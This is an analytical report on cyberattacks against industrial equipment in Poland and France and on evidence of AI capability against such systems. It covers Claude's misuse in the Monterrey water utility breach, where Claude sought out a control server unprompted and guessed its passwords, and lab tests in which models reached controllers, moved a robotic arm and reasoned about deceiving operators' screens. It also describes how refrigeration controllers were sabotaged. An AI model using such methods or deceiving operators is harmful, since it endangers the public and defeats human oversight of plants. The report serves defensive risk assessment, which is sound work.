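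The attackers explored the plant for a week. On the 29th they switched several industrial controllers into stop mode and set a password that kept the staff from restarting them. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down. At about 7:30 a.m., the staff began resetting the controllers to their factory settings and reloading saved copies of the control programs. The attackers remained in the network for more than two hours after that. Customers did not lose heat or electricity.

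Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska traced the attackers' servers to Static Tundra, a group that others have linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. The Hacker News (2026) reported that ESET and Dragos had each attributed the attacks, with moderate confidence, to a different group.

### Why switching off is easier

Grid operators need to open circuit breakers remotely every day, so an intruder who reaches the control system can cut power with the same commands. Doing so requires little of the process knowledge that Stuxnet's builders needed, and the result appears on the screen within seconds.

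To break a generator, an attacker has to push it beyond its limits while keeping its safety system from intervening. Opening a breaker usually protects equipment, because a disconnected line carries no dangerous current. Relays cause blackouts when they cut power to prevent damage. An attacker who sends clumsy commands to a grid will therefore tend to cause an outage, even if the aim was destruction.

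The attackers in Ukraine and Poland found it easy to ruin electronic devices by corrupting their software. These devices are small and cheap compared with a transformer, but somebody has to visit each site to replace or reload them. Destroying them can also work against the attacker. Once the remote terminal units at the Polish farms stopped working, the attackers could no longer send commands through them either.

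Crews can restore power by hand because the breakers are usually undamaged. A crew needs transport, keys, a telephone and somebody who knows which lines are safe to reconnect. It does not need the control room's computers, so software cannot stop it from closing the breakers. The Ukrainian cases hardly tested the limits of this method. Ukrainian companies had staff who knew how to run the network by hand, and a company that has automated its substations and cut its crews would recover more slowly. Manual operation also takes more people for as long as it lasts, and crews cannot easily travel during missile strikes.

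### Maschmeyer's three-way trade-off

Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist, used the Ukrainian attacks to argue that cyberattacks generally achieve less than people expect. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he compared them to the older work of spies and saboteurs, who also exploit weaknesses in somebody else's system and depend on staying hidden. He identified three things that an attacker wants:

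- **Speed** is how quickly the attacker can prepare and carry out the operation.
- **Intensity** is how much harm it does, in severity and in the number of people affected.
- **Control** is how far the attacker can determine what the system does and keep the effects within the intended limits.

Maschmeyer argued that improving an attack's speed, intensity or control tends to worsen the other two. An attacker who moves quickly has less time to study the target, so the commands are more likely to fail or do something unintended. An attacker who wants a large effect has to reach more systems or more sensitive ones, which takes longer and gives defenders more chances to notice. The Kyiv attack fits this argument well, since its makers apparently attempted much more than the 2015 attackers and lost control of the result.

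The clearest example of lost control is NotPetya, a program that Sandworm released in Ukraine in June 2017 through an update to accounting software. It spread quickly on its own, and Sandworm could not control where it went. It reached companies around the world, including Russian ones, and cost them billions of dollars.

The later attacks on energy companies allow a rough check of the argument:

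| Target | Time in the network before the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Ukrainian companies, 2015 | More than six months | 225,000 customers without power for hours |
| Ukrainian substations, 2022 | About four months | Outage of less than a day, size unpublished |
| Large Polish heating plant, 2025 | Up to nine months | Security software stopped the attack |
| Small Polish heating plant, 2025 | 11 days | Turbine stopped briefly, no customers affected |

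The first, second and fourth rows fit Maschmeyer's argument, because less preparation went with a smaller effect or a narrower attack. Proska and colleagues also observed that Russian attacks on Ukrainian control systems had become quicker to prepare and narrower since 2016, and estimated that Sandworm might have developed the October 2022 method in only two months. The large Polish plant is harder to fit, because CERT Polska could not confirm that the intruders of March 2025 were the same people as those of December, and good security software probably explains the failure better than the attackers' pace does. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and attacks that fail early often stay secret.

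### Would the trade-off bind an AI?

Part of the trade-off comes from the limits of human labour. In 2015 the attackers had to learn three control systems, and the intruders at the large Polish plant worked mostly during business hours, perhaps to blend in or because those were their own working hours. AI agents could study several companies at once and do in days some of the reading that takes a human team months.

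Agents could also correct some of the mistakes that weakened these attacks. The program that damaged equipment at the Polish farms went through devices in order and skipped the rest of a group after one failed attempt. At the smaller heating plant, the attackers failed to connect to some motor controls, most likely because they had not studied them well enough. An LLM agent might have tried another way in, as the agents at Hugging Face did. The attackers in Ukraine and Poland had live connections to the equipment, so an agent in their place would have had the quick feedback that was missing at Natanz.

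The only direct evidence of AI in these attacks is a program that the attackers used to erase files at the manufacturing company. CERT Polska thinks an LLM largely wrote it, partly because it contained nonsensical comments. The program destroyed the files by overwriting about two thirds of each one, apparently to save time, but its method was slower than overwriting everything. This suggests that at least one attacker was already using AI for sabotage in 2025 without checking its output closely, but it is weak evidence of what newer models would produce.

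Working faster would still make an attacker easier to notice, as the traffic from OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Normal traffic on a control network is regular and sparse, so an operator would probably notice hundreds of agents probing it. An attacker could slow the agents down to hide them, but would lose some of the speed, as expected from Maschmeyer's argument.

Causing physical damage would also remain hard, though less so than at Natanz. An attacker cannot rehearse destroying a generator on a live grid without alerting its operators. But anyone with enough money can buy and test protective relays, unlike Iranian centrifuges, and engineers routinely simulate grids on computers. The attacker would still need accurate information about the particular grid, including how its engineers had set the relays and which backups they had installed. A company's files may contain that information,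 but they may be wrong.

Maschmeyer's argument is weakest for an attacker who does not care about control. He was assessing the value of cyberattacks to governments, which usually want to hurt one opponent, avoid a war and keep their methods secret, so for them an attack that spreads to neutral countries is a failure. A human or AI that wants only to cause as much disruption as possible can give up that kind of control and keep the speed and intensity. Such an attacker still needs the commands to work, so mistakes like those at Kyiv would matter just as much.

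An AI could change these attacks most by increasing the number of targets. Few human teams can attack a control system, and a second target takes them nearly as much work as the first if it uses different equipment. Copies of an AI agent could attack many companies in parallel, but the companies would still have a limited number of repair crews. Suppose a region has ten crews and each needs an hour per substation, including the drive. They can reconnect 30 substations in three hours. If an attacker opens the breakers at 300, the last customers wait 30 hours, even if no equipment is broken and every crew works without a pause.

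## The attack on French supermarket refrigeration in October 2026

On the night of Sunday 11 October 2026, hackers changed the settings of refrigerators and freezers at about 700 French shops, and on Monday morning staff found the food inside warm and spoiled. The attackers in Ukraine and Poland had reached a few dozen sites at a time. Vie publique's *Cyberattaques contre des supermarchés*, a summary from the French government's public information service, reports the foreign ministry's view that no earlier cyberattack on French territory was meant as sabotage.

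### What happened in the shops

Early counts varied by company and by the news agency each company spoke to. The table combines figures that the chains gave AFP and Reuters. The AFP figures are as printed in Boursorama's *Des supermarchés français touchés par une cyberattaque inédite de leurs installations frigorifiques* and Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026), and the Reuters figures are as retold in HotNews.ro's *Noaptea în care frigiderele supermarketurilor din Franța s-au încălzit*.

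| Chain | Shops | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Intermarché and Netto | at least 300 | AFP |
| Intermarché | about 150 | Reuters |
| Coopérative U | fewer than 100, or more than 100 | AFP in French, AFP in English |
| Carrefour | 80 | Reuters |
| Monoprix | about 30, or 5 per cent of 490 | AFP, Reuters |

The low figures add up to about 350 shops and the high ones to a little over 500. Other chains, including E.Leclerc, gave no number. A month later C4, the government's centre for coordinating cyber crises, gave the official figure of about 700 retail sites, according to Boursorama's *La France fourbit sa riposte contre l'Iran après la cyberattaque*, another AFP report. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) cites the Paris prosecutor's office for the same number. The official figure is the best estimate available, because investigators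 were looking for victims beyond the companies that had spoken to the press.

Intermarché told Reuters that refrigerators in its 150 shops had heated to 50 °C for six hours. The attackers had set that temperature, and the cabinets' actual temperatures probably varied. One Intermarché in La Haye, Normandy, said that some of its display cabinets had reached 80 °C and that it had lost all its stock, according to IT Masters Mag's *Ciberataque a Danfoss apaga refrigeración en Francia*.

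The heat also started fires. C4 counted at least 15 and the prosecutor about 20, according to Diario TI's *Francia culpa a Irán del sabotaje a la refrigeración de 700 supermercados*, so roughly 2 or 3 per cent of the sites had one.

The government estimates the food losses at several tens of millions of euros, but has published no overall figure for the damage. The estimate is plausible. The owner of an Intermarché in Haguenau, in Alsace, told reporters that she had lost about €50,000, according to El Cronista's *Hackearon las heladeras de cientos de supermercados en Francia*, and 700 losses of that size would come to €35 million. But losses varied widely between shops. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack* reports combined losses of €270,000 at two Haguenau supermarkets. Intermarché expected trouble recovering the money because it believed shops' insurance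 did not cover this kind of incident.

### Defrosting without end

Moisture from the air freezes onto the cold coil inside a freezer, and a thick layer of frost stops the coil from cooling properly. The cabinet's controller therefore stops the cooling from time to time and lets the coil warm up, often with a heater. Defrosting is harmless because it is short.

According to Diario TI's summary of the C4 report, the attackers started defrost cycles with no time limit, raised the defrosting temperature and disabled the temperature probe alerts. The limits that normally made defrosting safe were settings in the controller, so the attackers could change them. The boiler in the earlier household example had a cut-out that worked regardless of commands sent over the network. A similar device on the heaters should have kept a cabinet from getting hot enough to burn, so the fires suggest that some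 cabinets had none or that it failed.

The attackers warmed the frozen food with the shops' own electricity and heaters, so they did not have to bring anything destructive to the shops. Warming a tonne of ice from −18 °C and melting it takes about 100 kilowatt-hours of energy, and frozen food needs somewhat less because it is not all water. The food was already next to the coils, and the shops were closed for the night, so it could warm for hours before anybody opened a cabinet.

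Attackers in Ukraine also used a routine command, but a blackout ends once crews close the breakers again. A shop can restart its freezers just as easily, but it cannot sell food that has thawed. Misusing a machine's normal functions therefore does more lasting harm when the machine protects something perishable.

Unlike Stuxnet's builders, the attackers needed to know almost nothing about the physical process they were disrupting. Everyone knows that meat spoils at 50 °C, and it does so in every shop, whatever the layout of the cabinets.

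### Easy to enter

Bill Moore, who runs an industrial cybersecurity firm, told Reuters that the makers of refrigeration controllers had expected a technician to adjust them in person. Shops later connected them to the internet so that maintenance companies could adjust them remotely. Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks* quotes Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the French security firm Synacktiv, as saying that a user opens a web page, enters a password and sets the temperature. That page should have been visible only inside the shop, but on many systems anyone on the internet could reach it.

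Many of the controllers came from Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer. It told AFP that most of the affected devices were old models that no longer received software or security updates, and that it had long advised customers to replace them. Danfoss has an interest in blaming its customers, but Vincent Strubel, the head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, also blamed "basic security shortcomings", including weak passwords on refrigerators that anyone could find online.

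It is less clear how the attackers got past the password page at each shop. A source close to the prime minister said that ANSSI had identified a flaw in Danfoss software. Help Net Security's *Cyberattacks hit European grocers* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Claroty had disclosed several flaws in such controllers in August and that the manufacturers had released fixes, but there was no confirmation that the attackers used those flaws. Both explanations could be true, since one shop may have had a weak password and another an old flaw. Either way, the attackers could have got in without discovering a new flaw.

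### Who did it, and how much skill it took

On 9 November France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Paris prosecutor's office cited an attack method characteristic of the unit, the use of Farsi, and internet addresses that led to devices in Iran, according to Xinhua's *La France accuse l'Iran d'être responsable de la cyberattaque contre les frigos* (2026). C4 added that the attackers had used the same computers to search for other industrial equipment, with techniques the unit had used since at least April. A news channel linked to the unit publicised the attack on 13 October.

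Iran denies responsibility. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Cyberattaques en France* (2026), Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that a French government unable to manage refrigerators was blaming others for its failures. Another group could have planted the Farsi and the Iranian addresses, but the unit's working habits and computers would have been harder to imitate. The French case is fairly strong, though French state agencies collected and interpreted the evidence themselves.

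A military unit was involved, but the attack may not have required one. An amateur who found one shop's login page and guessed the password could probably have spoiled that shop's stock. The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026) reports that security professionals were at first unsure who might have carried out such a "madcap operation".

Reaching 700 sites in one night took more organisation. The attackers had to find the sites beforehand, learn the menus of more than one make of controller and act almost everywhere before the first victims could warn the rest. They may also have practised in late August, when refrigeration units at several shops on American military bases switched to defrosting. The Pentagon is treating those failures as a suspected hack, but investigators have not publicly established that the same people were responsible.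 Even if they rehearsed, the attack took far less work than Stuxnet, and most of that work was repetition.

The damage seems to have depended more on which machines were attacked than on the attackers' skill. In 2023 and 2024, according to the Irish Times, the same unit broke into Israeli-made industrial controllers at water, manufacturing and transport facilities in several American states and caused minimal disruption. On the night of the October attack, the attackers also reached equipment at small French hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises*. Of these attacks, only the one on refrigeration destroyed goods worth tens of millions of euros.

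There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI. Hindustan Times reports that investigators have not said whether it played any part. A spokesperson for Belgium's cybersecurity centre warned that AI can now help attackers exploit weaknesses like these, but she was speaking generally and offered no evidence about this attack.

The case supports the premise that some serious harms can be done entirely through a digital interface. Every known step, from finding the controllers to changing the temperature, took place on a network, and nobody had to enter a shop or collect any money. The attackers had a live connection, so they could see at once whether a setting had changed. A program able to do the same things would not have needed a body. The case does not show whether current AI systems could have planned and carried out the campaign.

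### One product in many shops

Competing supermarket chains often buy refrigeration equipment from the same few suppliers. Paris prosecutors named two makes of controller, Danfoss and Dixell, according to The National's *Trail of Iran’s fridge hackers traced to US equipment* (2026). An attacker who had learned to start a defrost on one Danfoss model could do it in an Intermarché, a Carrefour or a butcher's shop that used the same model.

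Repetition also makes an attack more worthwhile. Few people would spend months preparing to destroy €50,000 of frozen food in one shop. If the same preparation can be used against 700 shops, the effort per shop is much smaller, and the damage grows with each shop where the attack succeeds.

A shop was vulnerable only if it had the same equipment and its controller was open to the internet, and that exposure often depended on who ran its refrigeration. Carrefour said that 80 of its 6,000 sites, about 1.3 per cent, were affected, according to The Straits Times' *Hackers hit French supermarkets in attack disabling fridges*.

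A second wave of attacks hit at least nine other European countries on the night of 1 November. The Swedish chain ICA found that all 23 of its affected shops had connected their refrigeration outside the company's central network, according to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*. In Belgium, the attackers reached five Spar shops whose independent owners had their own refrigeration systems. No government has officially blamed anyone for the November wave.

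### What limited the damage

The heat spoiled food only in the cabinets the attackers controlled and, unlike a computer worm, could not spread to other shops. Some shops had resumed operations by the day after the attack, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack hits hundreds of supermarkets in France*. The chains had other shops, warehouses and suppliers, so people could still buy food. An attack on warehouses could have done more damage, because each one supplies many shops.

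Shops could also recover at the same time, because each supermarket, unlike a substation, had its own staff on site to empty the cabinets and throw away the food. Refrigeration engineers were scarcer. In November Stephan Moelans, the head of a Belgian refrigeration company, said he had begun sending out technicians at 1 a.m. and they had worked through the night and morning to disconnect units from the network, according to Cybernews' *Who’s behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe*.

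Help Net Security reports that a few French shops saved products because managers received alerts or because the attack came shortly before opening time. TechRadar's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir piraté les congélateurs de 700 supermarchés* reports that a later attack on a company that supplies cooling to the French blood service, which stores plasma for hospitals, had no serious consequences because somebody quickly noticed the rising temperature and corrected it. A cheap thermometer with its own alarm, separate from the controller, would therefore have protected many of the supermarkets.

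Such an alarm would matter more if an attack were harder to notice. Claroty's researchers showed in August that an intruder in one Danfoss controller could stop the cooling while falsifying the temperature readings, much as Stuxnet had replayed old readings at Natanz. Staff in the French shops knew that the food was ruined. If a freezer had warmed and cooled again while its readings stayed normal, a shop might have sold unsafe food.

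The simplest protection was to take the controllers off the internet, but many owners were slow to do it. The security company Forescout counted nearly 5,000 Danfoss systems still exposed in the week before the November wave. Another company, Rapid7, counted nearly 1,000 after it, though the two firms may have used different methods.

Britain acted before anyone attacked. In late October a refrigeration consultancy found a serious flaw in equipment that British companies used widely. The companies, security researchers and government agencies kept it secret while they disconnected thousands of controllers that ran tens of thousands of refrigerators and freezers, according to a BBC investigation retold in Enikos.gr's *Βρετανία*. Some staff were told to unplug network cables and watch the temperatures themselves. An employee of one large chain said it had taken hundreds of devices offline every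 day for a week. A shop that disconnects its controllers has to send for a technician when a temperature needs adjusting.

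## AI systems tried on industrial equipment

It is not known whether AI played any part in the French refrigeration attack. People have used AI against other industrial equipment, though, and companies and government bodies have tested models on such equipment in laboratories. There is no public evidence so far that an AI has damaged a working plant.

Reaching a controller, moving a machine and causing chosen damage in an unfamiliar plant are easy to confuse. An intruder who reaches a controller can read its data or send it commands. Moving a machine requires sending a command that makes a motor, valve or robot do something. Causing chosen damage also requires working out which commands would do that harm in that plant and getting them past the safety systems. Stuxnet's builders did all of this at Natanz, but they needed a great deal of knowledge about the plant's process.

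### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026 an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of government data and civilian records. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered much of the attacker's material and found that Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models had done core parts of the work. One victim was Monterrey's public water company, which serves about five million people, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic's Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026). (OT, operational technology, means the systems that run machinery.) Gambit asked Dragos to help investigate that intrusion. Dragos examined more than 350 items, mostly malicious scripts written by AI, and summarised its findings in *AI in the Breach*.

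The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude wrote tools, tried them and rewrote the ones that failed. Its main program grew to 17,000 lines, and its program for controlling hijacked computers went from a basic version to a professional one within two days. Claude relied on publicly documented techniques throughout.

The GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine, for its article *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack*, that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise the material, and that the company had banned the accounts. TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks* says AI ran about 75 per cent of the commands on remote machines across the whole campaign. Like Anthropic's estimate for the Chinese campaign of 2025, this figure measures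 only how much of the work AI did.

While exploring the network, Claude found a server that connected the office computers to the systems that monitor and control the utility's equipment. Nobody had told it to look for industrial systems. It identified the server's purpose, judged it a valuable target and noticed that a single password protected it. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had entered the control systems.

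The utility's password was evidently not a factory default, nor easy to guess from what the attacker knew about the utility. That was a weak defence, since several of the Polish energy sites attacked a few weeks earlier still had factory passwords on their equipment.

A correct guess would have let the attacker reach industrial equipment, but there is little evidence of what would have followed. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial systems before Claude pointed one out, and Dragos saw no sign that they understood such systems. The rest of the campaign was about stealing data. Within hours of getting access to the office network, Claude supplied the knowledge needed to recognise an industrial target.

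Dragos' *AI Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, the download page for its full report, calls the case the first documented AI-assisted attack on an industrial environment, although the attacker apparently never got into one. Dragos' own summary is more restrained, stating that current models do not give attackers new abilities specific to industrial systems and that Dragos has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. The summary is easier to believe because Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and gains nothing by playing down the threat. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, from the water industry's centre for sharing security warnings, also concludes that such attacks are not yet autonomous but that AI makes common weaknesses faster to exploit.

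### AI-written tools for Siemens controllers

Attackers had used AI to learn about industrial equipment before Monterrey. Help Net Security's *The energy sector is ground zero for global cyber activity* (2025) describes a study by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. According to the study, CyberAv3ngers, a group suspected of links to Iran, used GPT models to research industrial controllers. The study found few explicit reports of AI in attacks on energy companies, perhaps only because victims rarely report it.

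On 19 August 2026 five American agencies reported that attackers had moved from studying industrial controllers to connecting to them. The National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency jointly issued the warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). PLC stands for programmable logic controller, the usual engineering name for an industrial controller. Siemens also made the controllers at Natanz.

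According to the agencies, unnamed attackers use public scanning services to find Siemens controllers in the United States that are open to the internet. They use AI to write and revise scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring software, and they get into devices whose owners never set a proper password. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory and the program it runs. The targets include Siemens' safety controllers, which run safety systems in some plants.

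The agencies think the attackers are probably learning about particular sites and preparing to disrupt them later. They list possible consequences, including accidents, broken equipment and long stoppages, but report no case of any of them. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, a summary from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing. TechRadar goes well beyond this in the headline of *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware*, where it says the hackers are hitting critical infrastructure on an unprecedented scale.

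The agencies claim that AI "dramatically" reduces the time and expertise such tools require. This is plausible, but they did not explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts, or compare the scripts with what a competent programmer could produce. The scripts rely on free software that can already communicate with Siemens controllers, so much of the specialised work was done before any AI was involved.

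Attackers have caused physical harm without any publicly known help from AI. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that over about six months, attackers disrupted water and sewage utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Such attacks are still rare. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that Waterfall Security Solutions, a vendor, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025.

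### Booz Allen's laboratory factory

The strongest evidence that an AI can operate machinery through its controls comes from Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting company. It published the results on 6 October 2026, five days before the French attack.

Booz Allen's engineers used an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that imitates a factory. It has hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor and its drive, and a robotic arm, as well as the supervisory software that operators use to monitor and control a plant. As in many factories, the network has separate zones for offices and production. Infocom, a Greek technology site, reports that the company used two leading AI models but declined to name them. The engineers gave the models general directions and the ranges of network addresses to work in, but no source code, engineering documents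 or training in industrial systems.

The models achieved all eight objectives Booz Allen had set. They mapped the network, matched equipment to known weaknesses, wrote working attacks and crossed into the production zone. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone, which leaves staff little time to notice and respond.

The models also recovered from mistakes. In the test on the supervisory software, a model edited the wrong version of the operators' display and saw that nothing had changed. It looked up which sessions were live, found the right version and took over the control room's screen. It also discovered that the software already had open connections to 14 devices, including every controller the model had identified, so one break-in gave it a route to all of them.

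The model concluded that it could send commands to the controllers while making "the operator screens lie", as Stuxnet's pressure attack had done. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that this was only an inference, and that nobody demonstrated the model deceiving an operator with false measurements.

Only some of the tests made a machine move. In the clearest case, an agent found a robotic arm's programming interface, gained administrator rights, mapped the arm's protected zones and movement limits, and moved it within minutes. In another test, a model found a protective relay that kept trying to connect to a device that never responded. The model flagged the relay as critical to safety and found a way to impersonate the missing device. This might have let it control the relay under the right conditions, but it did not take control.

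People had to approve each use of a weakness and each action with a physical effect. The approvals probably slowed the models, and an attacker would not wait for permission. The approvals also make the tests less informative about accidents, because an engineer who knows the equipment can refuse a command that would break it.

Firewalls, separation between zones and security software slowed the models, blocked some of their actions or raised alerts. One controller at first rejected a stop command. On one run, a motor would not start remotely because its local-control setting blocked network commands. Such a setting protects a motor best when it can only be changed with a switch on the machine. The models often found another method or route, and they became harder to detect once they used the equipment's own commands over trusted connections.

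Booz Allen chose the objectives and built the environment, and no one outside the company has repeated the tests. It also has a commercial interest in the result. Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 industrial security assessments, and ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* reports that the company launched a product for misleading AI attackers alongside another report on the danger they pose. The arm presumably moved, but a company selling protection has little incentive to set an objective that its models would fail, so this interest casts more doubt on the choice of examples than on the examples themselves.

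### Plans and simulations

In a study published in October 2026, the cybersecurity company Frenos tested a narrower skill. It gave ten models a description of an industrial target, their starting access, the available actions and a goal, and asked them to put the steps of an attack in order. It then checked in simulation whether each plan would have reached the goal. The study included 16,980 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

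Success rates varied a great deal, according to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*. "Open-weight" means that anyone can download the model.

| Models | Share of attempts that produced a working plan |
|---|---|
| Three best leading models | 92.9%, 91.9%, 89.5% |
| Three other leading models | 31.9%, 18.8%, 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
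| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaker ones were older, less capable or more inclined to refuse. The gap between models is wide enough that "AI can plan attacks on power grids" is true of some and mostly false of others available in the same period.

Frenos also distinguished coverage, the share of attack routes that a model completed at least once, from consistency, the share of all attempts that succeeded. A model that succeeds once in five tries on every route has a coverage of 100 per cent and a consistency of 20 per cent. Low consistency matters a lot to an attacker who has no simulator and gets a single try at the real plant, but less to one who can check plans in a simulator and discard the bad ones.

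Even the good models sometimes left out necessary steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos stressed that it had not shown a model finding a target by itself or carrying out an attack. The question included the information that is hardest to get in a real attack, so the study suggests only that several models can reason well about an industrial attack once somebody has told them what the plant contains.

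Two other studies have the same limitation, because the researchers already had a model of the plant. In *AttackLLM*, Ahmed (2025) had language models use an industrial system's data and design to write attack patterns for training alarms, and compared these with patterns from human experts. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant much faster than usual. Both studies had a defensive purpose.

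The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which sells no security products, required models to carry out an attack on a simulated industrial network, not just plan it. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this seven-step attack and on the 32-step attack on a company network described earlier. The newest models averaged fewer than two of the seven industrial steps, and the best run completed three.

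AISI also found that results improved steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in an attempt. Going from 10 units of computing to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, with no sign of a ceiling. An attacker can therefore make some progress by paying for more computing, though each further gain costs more.

The February industrial scores are probably out of date as a sign of safety, since the seven models tested are several generations old and all came out before Claude Mythos Preview, which finished the company network. In December AISI reported on a much better protected company network, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. That network contained no industrial equipment and nobody was defending it,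 and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

### How much an AI still needs to know about the plant

The evidence so far looks like this:

| | In a laboratory or simulation | In a working plant |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a controller | Shown, including on real controllers | Shown for people using AI-written scripts; Claude's attempt at Monterrey failed |
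| Moving a machine | Shown, with human approval | No public case |
| Causing chosen damage in an unfamiliar plant | Not shown; models have planned attacks from information that researchers gave them | No public case |

AI has made the written part of process knowledge much easier to acquire. At Monterrey, Claude recognised an industrial server and read its manual for someone who apparently knew nothing about either. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechTarget that AI can take in technical drawings and process manuals from public sources, so anyone determined enough can learn how a plant's controls work.

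Some knowledge about a particular plant is also stored in its computers. The agent that charted the robotic arm's limits had no engineering documents and had to get those limits through the network. An intruder in a real plant can get settings, alarm limits and control programs the same way. According to TechTarget's description of Dragos' annual report, several human groups already copy such files and study how to disrupt the related processes. An AI could read the files faster, though they may be incomplete or out of date.

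The rest has to come from watching the process or experimenting on it. In AISI's December test, models learned an unfamiliar network by forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours. Those experiments were on computers, where a wrong guess usually produces an error message. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) notes that unexpected traffic or commands can disturb industrial systems, so even a failed attempt may interrupt a plant.

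Researchers at the security company Forescout worked with Claude to adapt a known attack from one industrial controller to another model from the same manufacturer. This took 8 hours 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in fees for using Claude, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. Claude followed false leads and needed the researchers to steer it, but once it could run its own code on the controller, it wrote several working programs for the next stage within minutes. The researchers permanently disabled the controller when they tried to take the attack further, according to TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*. Forescout concluded that substantial barriers remain, although the cost and expertise required could fall considerably as models improve.

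A broken controller might stop production in a working plant, but the attacker did not choose that damage. The attacker loses the connection, the plant's staff learn that something is wrong, and an engineer replaces the controller. An AI that experiments carelessly on a live plant is therefore more likely to cause a stoppage than an explosion, for the same reason that clumsy commands to a power grid usually cause a blackout.

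Causing a particular kind of damage is not always the hardest part, however, because some processes, such as the French shops' refrigeration, need almost no study. An AI would only have had to reach those controllers and change a few settings, and the Booz Allen tests suggest that leading models can do this in a laboratory. The tests are much weaker evidence about a chemical works or a turbine hall, because the laboratory had a motor and an arm but no hot liquid, pressure or chemical reaction that could run out of control, and none of the objectives was to break anything.

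A working plant can be harder to attack than the laboratory because it has mechanical safety devices that no command can override, people walking past the machines, and old equipment that nobody has documented. Booz Allen called its findings preliminary and said that the effects in a real plant would depend on its layout, its equipment, its engineered safeguards and the attacker's access. But many real sites are worse protected than a laboratory built by security specialists. The models in Chantilly mostly used default passwords and the equipment's own commands, and the American agencies found controllers on the open internet whose owners had never set a password.

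## How large the damage could be: blackouts, software failures and human repair

The attack on French supermarkets destroyed food worth tens of millions of euros, and the longest outages hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015 lasted about six hours. People who fear an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure usually imagine something much larger, such as a blackout that covers a third of a country for a week. No cyberattack has come close to that, so estimates rely on hypothetical scenarios and on large failures with other causes.

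### A hundred million people without power

In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Matthew van der Merwe estimated that an attack on the American grid would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

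A rough check supports this. A hundred million people without power for a week would lose 16.8 billion person-hours of electricity. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine cut power to 225,000 customers for at most six hours, or 1.35 million customer-hours, which is about 12,000 times less. Many customers are households of several people, so the true ratio may be nearer 5,000. The cost is about $143 per person per day, a little over half of what the average American produces, which is reasonable because some businesses have generators and others can catch up later.

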